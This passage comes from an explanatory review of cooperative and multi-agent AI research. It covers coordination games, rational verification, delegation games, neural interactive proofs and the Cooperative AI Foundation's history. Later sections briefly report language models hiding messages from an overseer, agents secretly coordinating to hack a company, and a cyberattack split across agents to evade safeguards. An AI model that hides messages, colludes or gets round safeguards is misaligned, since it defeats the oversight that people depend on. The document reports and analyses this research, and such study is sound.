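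They illustrate their doubt with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. Alice presses one of several buttons, each of which lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can always tell the animal from the bulb's number, so the two have nothing to agree on. Self-play agents still failed with strangers, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used. When the researchers trained Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he guessed correctly with every partner.

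To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this kind, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten with varied starting positions. From time to time, they had every pair in the second group play together, saved every tenth position, and started later training games from those positions. The agents still learned only by playing with copies of themselves.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
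|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Strangers never had trouble cooperating in two of the kitchens, and varied starting positions nearly solved the problem in a third kitchen. Gessler and colleagues' conclusion that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination is a little too strong for the other two, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remain. Agents may also have learned from the saved positions how other agents play, such as where they leave their plates. But cross-play scores in these two kitchens more than doubled without any joint training, so unfamiliar positions clearly caused much of the failure.

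OvercookedV2 makes the cooks depend on each other's information. Each cook sees only a small area around it, the recipe changes at random, and in the hardest kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make. In the "grounded" kitchens, that cook can give up some reward to display the recipe to the other, as Alice does when she removes the wall. In the "test-time" kitchens, the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct and have to work out a code while they play. In the "demo" kitchens, one cook has to show the other what to make by starting to cook it. The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores for the simpler version of each type of kitchen.

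| Method | Grounded | Test-time | Demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play with varied starts | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Varied starts still help in the demo kitchen, but scores in the other two stay negative. Self-play agents typically signalled the recipe by putting an ingredient on a counter, but strangers misread the signal and kept delivering the wrong dish. Fictitious Co-Play has small gaps mainly because it scores poorly with everyone. Gessler and colleagues expected Off-Belief Learning to do well in the grounded kitchens and badly in the test-time ones, but didn't test it.

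### Language models as strangers

Other-Play assumes that the players share no labels, but people often use shared labels to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York would go to meet, which can't be answered without some knowledge of the city. Language models are trained on text about the same cities, so they might find a common choice where conventional learners can't.

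In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) of BOLD, the new Oxford laboratory, used nine small games to test how language models cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Some models chose each move from a written description, and others wrote a program that played the game for them. The researchers told the models in the prompts that their partner would be an independent agent, and asked them to aim for the best score with such partners.

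Most of the models did badly in the cat-and-dog game. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, identified any meaning for the light as arbitrary, but chose "on" for the cat and called this the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on" as an equally natural signal for the dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have scored by removing the wall. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually did remove it.

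Hayler and colleagues also told each model that it was playing with an identical copy of itself. A model that consistently treats one convention as natural should then be able to rely on the light and earn 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, and removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. The models seem to act as if an obvious convention exists without having a consistent one.

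Shared language did help in some games. In one, the models' programs matched the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2, in order, and coordinated almost perfectly, while methods without labels can get only a safe, lower reward. But in a similar game where the opposite matching paid more, the same habit conflicted with the better matching and lowered the scores. A new lever game creates the same conflict, with one lever that pays 1.01 and another marked by a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

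Newer models have since replaced most of those in the main experiments, and the few newer results are mixed. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short set of written principles. The first version told them to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could replace with an equivalent one. The models that chose their own moves then removed the wall consistently. Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2 in five. The programs improved in only two games. The researchers then had a language model search for better wording, using only two games and one inexpensive model. The new version was about two-thirds shorter, helped Grok more than the first, and brought modest gains when programs by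 different models played together.

Written principles like these come close to what Treutlein and colleagues wanted designers to share, since they state an idea and leave the implementation open. Rival developers must still adopt the same text. The principles can also make agents too cautious. Agents with the first set kept taking the safe option even in games where the players had time to develop a convention together. Hayler and colleagues prefer this caution to agents confidently misunderstanding each other, and note that Off-Belief Learning would have the same weakness.

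## How can one predict what a group of rational agents will do?

Michael Wooldridge's group predicts what agents will do by reasoning from a description of their options and goals. Its conclusions cover every course of events that the description allows, while the learning groups train agents and observe their behavior in a sample of test games.

The approach grew out of *verification*, checking that a program behaves as its designer intended. In *model checking*, the most successful automated form of verification, an engineer describes the program as a finite set of states with possible moves between them. An algorithm then checks whether a required property holds on every path through the states. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification*, argued that such a check is incomplete when the agents belong to different owners. Bidders on eBay, for example, often wait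 until the last moment because the auctions have deadlines. Checking only which bids the software permits, without considering what the bidders want, won't predict this.

*Rational verification* considers only behaviour that could come from a Nash equilibrium. Each agent has a goal written in *temporal logic*, a language for statements about what happens over time. In linear temporal logic (LTL), $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", so $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{crash}$ means that the system never crashes. $\mathbf{GF}\,\textit{charge}$ means it is always true that the agent will eventually charge, so it charges infinitely often. An agent prefers any run of the system that satisfies its goal to any run that doesn't, and has no other preferences. The analyst picks a property and checks whether it holds in some Nash equilibrium, or in every one.

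### Two robots and one charging dock

Suppose two cleaning robots from different firms share a charging dock. At every step, each robot either asks for the dock or waits, and each can see what the other did. A robot that asks alone charges for that step. If both ask, they block each other and neither charges. The goal of robot $i$ is $\mathbf{GF}\,c_i$, where $c_i$ means that robot $i$ is charging. The building's manager wants to know whether both robots will keep getting charged.

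Taking turns is an equilibrium, since both robots reach their goals. But if robot 1 always asks, robot 2 can never charge, so robot 1 can keep the dock to itself in equilibrium. Even a run in which both robots wait forever can come from an equilibrium, if each follows the rule "wait, but if the other ever asks, ask at every step from then on". The first robot to ask would then charge only once, which doesn't satisfy its goal. The manager's property therefore holds in some equilibria but not in all.

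Now suppose that when both robots ask, the dock goes to the one that didn't use it last. A robot that always asks will charge at least every other step, whatever the other does. A robot that stopped charging in any run would gain by switching to this strategy, so both robots keep charging in every equilibrium. Ordinary model checking wouldn't detect the improvement, because both robots can wait forever under either rule.

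The new rule doesn't guarantee that the robots use the dock efficiently. They could leave it idle for a thousand steps at a time and still satisfy their goals, because $\mathbf{GF}$ sets no deadline.

The example also shows how an algorithm can search for equilibria. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) proves a test for a class of goals that includes the two robots' goals. A run can come from an equilibrium if a threat deters every agent that misses its goal from departing from the run. The threat is that, whenever such an agent departs, the others can keep it from its goal from then on. This threat is always available under the first dock rule but never under the second.

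### How hard is the question?

With LTL goals and an LTL property, rational verification is *2EXPTIME-complete*. The worst-case running time grows roughly like $2^{2^n}$ with the size $n$ of the problem, and no cleverer algorithm can avoid double-exponential growth. For $n = 5$ the formula gives about 4 billion, and for $n = 6$ about 18 billion billion. Gutierrez and colleagues showed that simpler goals make the problem much easier:

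| Agents' goals | Property to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete, the same as ordinary LTL model checking |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
| Long-run average reward | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average reward | GR(1) | NP-complete |

GR(1) is a restricted part of LTL. Its formulas have the form "if certain things happen infinitely often, then certain other things do too". Many practical requirements fit this form, such as "if requests keep coming, answers keep coming".

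Even the easier cases need a list of the system's states, which grows quickly. Ten robots that can each be in ten places have 10 billion joint positions. Under partial observation, where agents don't see everything, the general problem is undecidable for more than two agents, which means that no algorithm can answer every case. The learning groups' agents usually work under partial observation, so exact analysis seems best suited to small, well-defined parts of a system, such as the rule for sharing a dock.

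Wooldridge's group built software for this kind of analysis. An early prototype, EAGLE, took a strategy for each agent and checked whether the strategies formed an equilibrium. Its successor, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), searches for the strategies itself. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The user describes the system in a simple modelling language, gives each agent an LTL goal and states a property. EVE checks whether the system has any equilibrium and whether the property holds in some or all of them. It can also produce strategies that form an equilibrium.

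EVE turns the problem into a collection of *parity games*, in which two players move along a graph whose states carry numbers. The first player wins if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. These games suit the question about threats because one player can represent an agent that departs from the plan and the other can represent all the remaining agents. Gutierrez and colleagues report that EVE compares well with other tools, but the parity games can still be doubly exponential in the size of the input.

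EVE also gives the same equilibria for any two models that behave identically. Equilibria can differ between such models when strategies depend on how the modeller defined the states. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) shows that this does not happen in two-player games with temporal-logic goals.

### Learning when nobody has a model

EVE needs a complete model with no chance events. Lewis Hammond, then a doctoral student at Oxford, worked with Wooldridge and others to remove both requirements. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021) introduced Almanac, an actor-critic method for agents that must satisfy LTL goals in an unknown environment.

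Almanac converts each goal into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress towards it. The agents receive a reward of 1 whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state, and a run satisfies the goal if this happens infinitely often. Ordinary discounting, which applies at every step, can favour a plan that is less likely to satisfy the goal. Suppose a safe plan is certain to bring a reward every tenth step, while a risky plan brings one at every step but has a 10% chance of breaking the robot at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky plan is worth 9 and the safe one about 0.6. Almanac applies the discount only when a reward arrives, which makes the safe plan worth 10 and leaves the risky one at 9. A second value estimate breaks ties in favour of faster plans.

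Hammond and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, the method comes close to a locally best joint policy, or to the globally best one if all agents share a single set of parameters. In experiments on small random games with one to five agents, however, the learned policies' weighted probability of satisfying the goals mostly fell short of the optimum by 0.1 to 0.3, and in one case by 0.54. The researchers could only check games with up to 512 states, because on larger games PRISM, the model checker they used to compute the optimum, exceeded its limits of 16 gigabytes of memory and 12 hours.

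Almanac also does not address much of the original question. Its agents work as a team to maximise a weighted sum over all the goals, whereas the owners of the two robots have separate interests. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, returned to agents with separate goals and extended the equilibrium question to games with chance events.

### Delegation games: whose failure was it?

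When people hand decisions to machines, a bad outcome can have several causes. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these causes in a model where each person, the *principal*, delegates fully to one agent. In a simplified version of the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coastal road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces the value for each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast.

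| | Car 2: motorway | Car 2: coast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: motorway** | (3, 3) | (6, 2) |
| **Car 1: coast** | (2, 6) | (0, 0) |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (3, 3), with an average of 3. If the cars split up, the average is 4. Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, which mostly run from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* is how similar a car's preferences are to its passenger's. A car that seeks speed for a passenger who wants the sea view scores low.
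- *Individual capability* is how much of the payoff within its reach a car actually gets. If the other car takes the coast, a car can get anything from 0 to 6, so one that picks a road by tossing a coin gets 3 on average and scores 0.5.
- *Collective alignment* is how closely the cars' preferences agree with the good of the group. It limits what any cooperation can achieve. Here each car would ideally get 6, but the best possible average is 4.
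- *Collective capability* is how far the cars improve on their worst equilibrium. Cars that manage to split up half the time average 3.5, halfway between 3 and 4, and score 0.5.

The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose compared with their best possible average welfare $\hat{w}_\star$:

$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w} \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}^i\,(1-\mathrm{IA}^i) \;+\; r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0)\big] \;+\; R$$

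The first term comes from individual misalignment. In it, $\mathrm{IA}^i$ is agent $i$'s alignment, $\hat{m}^i$ is the strength of its principal's preferences, $n$ is the number of agents and $K$ is a constant. In the bracket, $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ is the loss that the agents' individual mistakes can cause in the worst equilibrium, and the other part is the loss from their failure to cooperate, where $\mathrm{CC}$ is collective capability. The number $r^*$ converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'.

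The remainder $R$ matters when no single conversion rate fits everyone. Suppose one passenger is about to miss a flight and the other is slightly bored, but both cars record the same payoff for the fast road. Both cars are perfectly aligned, because each ranks the outcomes as its passenger does. They may still cooperate perfectly and send the passenger with the flight along the coast. The paper's conclusion that the four properties are sufficient for good outcomes is too strong, because its proof also needs this extra condition on the stakes.

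Sourbut and colleagues also tested the measures on random games with about ten outcomes. They held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, using 25 new games at each setting. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. The bound became looser in larger games.

In a second test, they tried to estimate the measures from samples of play in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. An observer can compare the payoffs of a car and its passenger in whatever outcomes occur, but to judge capability, the observer also has to know what else the car could have achieved. None of the games involved trained agents, so it is still unclear whether the measures would help diagnose a real failure.

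### A weak verifier and a strong prover

A different problem arises when an agent is more capable than whoever has to check its work. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) adapts the *interactive proof* from the theory of computation, in which a trusted but limited *verifier* questions a powerful but untrusted *prover* and then accepts or rejects its claim. The proof system must be *complete*, so that the verifier probably accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and *sound*, so that the verifier probably rejects a false claim whatever the prover tries.

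Hammond and Adam-Day trained neural networks as both prover and verifier. The verifier's goal is to judge the claim correctly, and the prover's is to get the claim accepted, whether or not it is true. They proved that valid proof systems correspond to approximate equilibria of this game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds. One way to look for such an equilibrium is to have the verifier account for how the prover will learn. Simplifying that calculation gives the LOLA update, though the experiments used simpler training methods.

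In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same apart from their labels. It could ask the prover which point in one graph matched a given point in the other. Verifiers that could ask questions over several rounds learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, and those too weak to solve the task alone gained most. Three other protocols didn't help, including one where the prover sends a single message and the verifier can't ask questions. The task favours questioning, so this is weak evidence about the protocols in general.

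The second experiment used language models, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to judge whether a Python program met its written specification. For each programming problem, the researchers took two correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. They fine-tuned both models over eight rounds on conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

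Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone. The gain was largest, about 11%, when the verifier questioned either one prover or two provers that couldn't talk to each other. The two-prover version also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

Part of the gain came from a weak baseline. The lone verifier initially rejected too many programs, and training only on its correct verdicts made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the right answer during training, its average accuracy rose a lot, while the averages of the interactive protocols changed little. But the corrected training reduced persistent errors under every protocol, and debate between two opposing provers did particularly well.

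Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their method doesn't guarantee safety. Their theory concerns the worst case, but in their experiments they trained the models for average performance. The method also trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that could work on people too.

### What if the agents aren't rational?

The main objection to this line of work is that real agents are not fully rational, and their goals are not fully specified. The language model that kept cooperating with an opponent-shaping partner for almost no reward wasn't playing any equilibrium strategy. Nobody can extract a temporal-logic goal from a neural network, either. An analyst can write down what the owner asked for, but the agent may be pursuing a different goal.

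Gutierrez and colleagues call Nash equilibrium a "natural and appropriate starting point" and note that stricter definitions of rational choice exist. In the dock example, requiring a *strong* Nash equilibrium, where no group of agents can do better by changing their strategies together, rules out the run where both robots wait forever. But stricter definitions assume more rationality, so they don't help with agents that make mistakes.

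Delegation games allow for mistakes because they measure capability by degree. Sourbut and colleagues proved that in some games perfectly rational agents all get their ideal payoff, while agents with arbitrarily small lapses can end up with almost the worst. In other games small mistakes do little damage, and the researchers give a bound on it. An analyst would therefore have to find out which kind of game the agents are in before relying on an equilibrium prediction.

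Real systems mix conventional code, robots and human users, and their specifications may be incomplete. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) partly addresses this by letting a designer describe a set of strategies for one player and check them together. That player's program needn't be finished, but the other players' goals must still be known.

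Interactive proofs depend least on knowing the other agent, because soundness has to hold against any prover, rational or not. A trained verifier, however, has learned only from the provers used in training, and a new prover may find a trick that none of them tried.

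## How did research on cooperation come to be described as AI safety?

The paper that introduced COMA opens with practical uses such as self-driving vehicles and the routing of data through networks, and the QMIX paper opens with robot swarms and self-driving cars. Foerster's 2018 thesis also mentions the stock-market flash crash, so the worry that interacting programs could do harm was already present in this research, although his experiments measured rewards in games.

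More recent descriptions of similar work use the word "safe". In a profile of Foerster from 2023 or later, the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative calls zero-shot coordination "a crucial step towards safe human-AI coordination". According to the profile, he did this work at Facebook AI Research. The 2020 Other-Play experiments there measured the points scored in Hanabi by players that had not trained together. On WhiRL's website, a doctoral student in both FLAIR and WhiRL hopes to create agents that "safely work alongside humans". The student's first research topic is getting independently trained agents to cooperate, which is the problem Other-Play addressed. A university scholarship funds the student, so the wording doesn't simply reflect funding from a safety organisation.

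### An agenda that kept safety separate

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, who named the field of *cooperative AI*, treated it as distinct from safety. Their paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defined it as AI research that helps people, machines and organisations find ways to improve their joint welfare. Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind. None of them belonged to Whiteson's, Foerster's or Wooldridge's group.

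Dafoe and colleagues thought machine-learning researchers had paid too much attention to pure conflict. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games. In the large majority of them, the players have some interests in common. Yet the famous successes of multi-agent learning came in games of pure conflict such as chess, Go and poker. By their rough count, 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

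The agenda names four capabilities that agents need in order to cooperate, and illustrates each with a small game:

| Capability | Game | What can go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Two researchers each choose one of two topics | One doesn't know which topic the other prefers | Learning the other's preferences |
| Communication | Stag hunt | Each hunts hare for fear that the other will | Announcing "stag" |
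| Commitment | Chicken | Both drive straight and crash | One driver binds itself to going straight |
| Institutions | Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Repeated dealings, norms or enforceable rules |

In the first game, one researcher always does better by choosing topic C. The second is happy with either topic, as long as they work together. She gets 1 if their choices match, 0 if she works alone on topic D and −0.1 if she works alone on topic C, so she should choose C only if she thinks her colleague is more than about 52% likely to choose it. If she knows her colleague's preferences, she can expect her colleague to choose C and should choose it too.

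Understanding isn't enough in every game. In the stag hunt, an announcement works because a player who is believed has every reason to follow through. In chicken, both drivers want to announce that they are going straight, but each can pretend not to hear the other. A driver who really can't turn the wheel doesn't have this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could solve the problem by promising to cooperate if and only if the other does, but something has to make the promise binding, such as a contract or the prospect of future dealings.

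Much of the earlier research fits these headings, although nobody designed it for them. DIAL is about communication, Off-Belief Learning is about understanding, and the rule for sharing a charging dock is a small institution.

Dafoe and colleagues placed *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system's preferences match what its user intends, "largely outside" the field of cooperative AI. They called alignment a "vertical" problem because the human has priority over the machine. Cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems between several parties whose interests all count, and it takes their basic preferences as given. The researchers wanted cooperation to be an aim of AI research, alongside safety, fairness and interpretability. They also warned that, without a precise definition, the term "cooperative AI" could expand to include related ideas such as "aligned AI" and "beneficial AI".

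The distinction between cooperative AI and AI safety has since become less clear. A wiki entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, says that cooperative AI can "also be seen as part of the AI safety landscape" because failures of cooperation could lead to catastrophe.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

In May 2021, Dafoe and others published *Cooperative AI*, a comment in *Nature* that still based its argument mainly on digital assistants and self-driving cars. It also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The prospective trustees included Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

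The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. Its aims include reducing existential risks from conflict, and the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists cooperative AI as an example of this work. The funder therefore treats cooperation as a safety matter, at least today, while the 2020 agenda gave broader reasons for studying it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation pays for research grants, doctoral fellowships, workshops and contests. By December 2024, it had listed 12 grants. One of the two largest, each worth $500,000, helped to set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer, who is also a professor at Oxford. The laboratory aims to learn how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure" between AI systems. Another grant, of $134,175, supported a contest in which 117 teams submitted agents that had to cooperate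 with unfamiliar partners. The Foundation also supports early-career researchers through two outside programmes, described in its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. One of them, MATS, trains alignment researchers.

The field's public language has shifted towards risk. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* introduced a study of the risks from interacting agents and called for AI safety research to look beyond single systems. In June 2026, the Foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA in offering grants of up to $1 million. The programme is called the *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, though its name might earlier have referred to "cooperation" instead of safety.

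Research on cooperation came to be described as AI safety partly because advanced AI agents came into use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (2026) says that these agents are entering society much sooner than people expected when the charity began.

### The ties to Oxford

Oxford is connected to the Foundation more through people than through money. Lewis Hammond, who worked on Almanac, delegation games and interactive proofs, is its research director. In a biography for his talk on the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues, he named Wooldridge, Alessandro Abate and Julian Gutierrez as his Oxford supervisors. According to the Foresight Institute's *Lewis Hammond*, he was for a time both a doctoral student and the Foundation's acting executive director.

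Hammond writes in the Future of Life Institute's *Lewis Hammond* that he works on multi-agent systems partly because AI systems broadly more capable than humans may pose an existential risk.

Foerster is one of the Cooperative AI Foundation's advisors. He and Christian Schroeder de Witt received a grant of £166,370 for 2021 to 2023, which allowed Schroeder de Witt to join FLAIR as its first postdoctoral researcher. It was the only one of the 12 listed grants that went to Oxford. The foundation's summary describes research on agents that take account of how others learn, and doesn't mention safety. Both men contributed to the 2025 report.

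The Cooperative AI Foundation has also given doctoral fellowships to more Oxford researchers. Its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 16 fellows, including Julia Karbing and Sumeet Motwani, who were students of Schroeder de Witt and Philip Torr. The following year the Foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists two of Foerster's students among them, Alistair Letcher and Shashank Reddy Chirra. Letcher had led the work on Stable Opponent Shaping, and Chirra had helped test how language models coordinate with strangers.

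### Does the description fit?

The argument for calling this work safety research is that deployed agents will meet agents they weren't trained with. A developer can test an agent thoroughly on its own and still not know how it will behave around other agents. In the delegation game with two cars, each car does exactly what its passenger wants, yet both end up in a traffic jam they could have avoided.

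One reason to start this work early is that cooperation depends on established conventions and institutions, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, so the first widely used agents could lock in poor ones.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson, a research strategist at the Foundation, uses real events to argue that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe as a group. In one of his examples, hackers divided a cyberattack among several AI agents to get around the safeguards. In another, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

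These incidents are good evidence that researchers should study groups of agents, but much weaker evidence that agents should become better at cooperating. The OpenAI agents already cooperated well with one another, and being better at it could have made the attack worse.

Dafoe and colleagues had raised this objection to their own proposal in 2020. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. As an agent learns to recognise honest messages, it also learns to send convincing false ones. Cooperation can also hurt outsiders, for example when sellers agree to keep prices high.

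They answer with the hypothesis that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, and that these benefits will often outweigh the harm to outsiders, which is a secondary effect. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out when both sides have them, as when two chess players both take lessons, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They note that large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in evolution and history.

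The argument about coercion depends on the skill being widely shared. When only one of two language models could shape the other's learning, its partner in the prisoner's dilemma ended up with almost nothing. Even if the historical argument is right, outsiders can still lose in the meantime. Dafoe and colleagues treat it as an open question when cooperative skill does good.

The Cooperative AI Foundation responds with a policy of *differential progress*, which favors skills that raise welfare in many settings over skills that are equally useful for deceiving or disempowering others. The aim is sensible, but the two kinds of skill are hard to tell apart in advance. In 2023, for example, the Foundation gave Akbir Khan of University College London £10,000 for a project on scaling up opponent shaping. Khan and his co-authors published Shaper that year. The method helped its partner in one game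 but left the partner much worse off in another.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest some ways to sort skills. Contracts that bind several parties may favour cooperation more than commitments an agent makes alone, which can easily be threats. Open communication channels may also be fairly safe, since an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Opponent shaping does badly by these standards, because it doesn't require consent and a learning agent can't easily ignore it.

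Another objection is that cooperative AI takes preferences as given. If two agents both want something harmful, helping them cooperate makes matters worse, so this research can't replace alignment. In his fellowship profile, however, Letcher calls alignment between AI and humanity "less pressing than alignment between owners of AI and the rest of us". If he is right, the horizontal problem, which the 2020 agenda treated as separate from safety, is the more urgent part of safety.

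Results from toy games may not transfer to the settings where agents will be deployed. Dafoe and colleagues called for training environments in which cooperative skills are crucial to success and can be learned and measured, but a small game can meet that description without resembling those settings. The 2026 study of language models suggests that such games are still useful as tests. The cat-and-dog and lever games, first designed for small neural networks, exposed a weakness in commercial models. The training methods have so far transferred less well than the tests, since the researchers' remedy was a set of written principles rather than Other-Play or Off-Belief Learning.

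### New experiments as well as a new label

One way to tell whether the research changed, or only its label, is to look at what the experiments measure. A safety experiment would normally include an adversary, harm to someone outside the team, or a worst case. Research on zero-shot coordination mostly reports average scores, at first with separately trained agents as partners and later also with imitations of human players. The later partners are more realistic, but a low score still means lost points in a card game, so "safe" here mainly describes what the researchers hope the work will lead to.

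Other work has changed in substance. In Hammond and Adam-Day's interactive proofs, one model tries to convince another of false claims, which directly tests protection against a dishonest agent. Schroeder de Witt's doctoral work helped to establish cooperative deep multi-agent learning, and he now specialises in AI safety and multi-agent security, according to MATS's *Cooperative AI*. He has worked on *steganography*, which is hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones, and on attacks that deceive reinforcement learning agents.

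He is currently studying when threats from AI systems working together are impossible to detect, even in theory. Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* lists tougher rules for interaction between agents and methods for testing systems by attacking them among the project's planned results. A security researcher wants to know whether anyone would notice agents using the kind of working code that DIAL was designed to have them invent.

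The Foundation's 2026 fellowships include projects with the same reversed aim. One fellow will look for the internal circuits that let agents coordinate covertly, and another plans to use decoy agents to test whether other agents will collude.

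## What can go wrong when advanced AI agents interact?

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a long catalogue of the dangers that can arise when AI agents interact. The report sorts these dangers by how a group of agents fails and by what makes the failure likely. It leaves out any danger that a single AI system could cause in essentially the same way, including the alignment problem.

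Four of the 44 authors listed Oxford as an affiliation, and seven listed Google DeepMind. But Oxford researchers led three of the ten chapters on failures and their causes: Foerster on miscoordination, Hammond on collusion and Schroeder de Witt on security. Hammond also organised and edited the whole text, and Sumeet Motwani contributed one of its experiments. Neither Wooldridge nor Whiteson is an author. With so many contributors, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

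### Three ways for a group to fail

| Failure | The agents' goals | Do people want the agents to cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two self-driving cars both try to make way for an ambulance, but together they block it |
| Conflict | Partly different | Yes | Agents that share a lake take so many fish that the stock collapses |
| Collusion | Usually different, sometimes the same | No | Pricing programs at rival petrol stations learn to keep prices high |

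Some evidence supports the last two examples. When researchers had 15 language models manage shared resources such as a fishing lake, even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017. A study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition.

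Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with what people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Motwani and others on hidden messages between language models. GPT-2 couldn't send such messages, GPT-3.5 got them past an overseer 18% of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time.

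The optimism about miscoordination seems right for agents that can talk to each other, but the language models' trouble with the cat-and-dog game suggests it's less certain for agents that can't.

"Conflict" has an unusually broad meaning here. It covers any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off, as long as the agents' interests partly agree. By this definition a war is a conflict, and so is mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. However, the definition leaves out some cases that most people would call conflict. If one player defects while the other cooperates, any change that helps the victim makes the exploiter worse off. The same is true after a victim has paid a ransom. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as forms of conflict, but successful extortion can produce an outcome that the definition excludes.

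### Seven things that make failure more likely

The three failures depend on what the agents want. Hammond and colleagues add seven *risk factors* that mostly don't.

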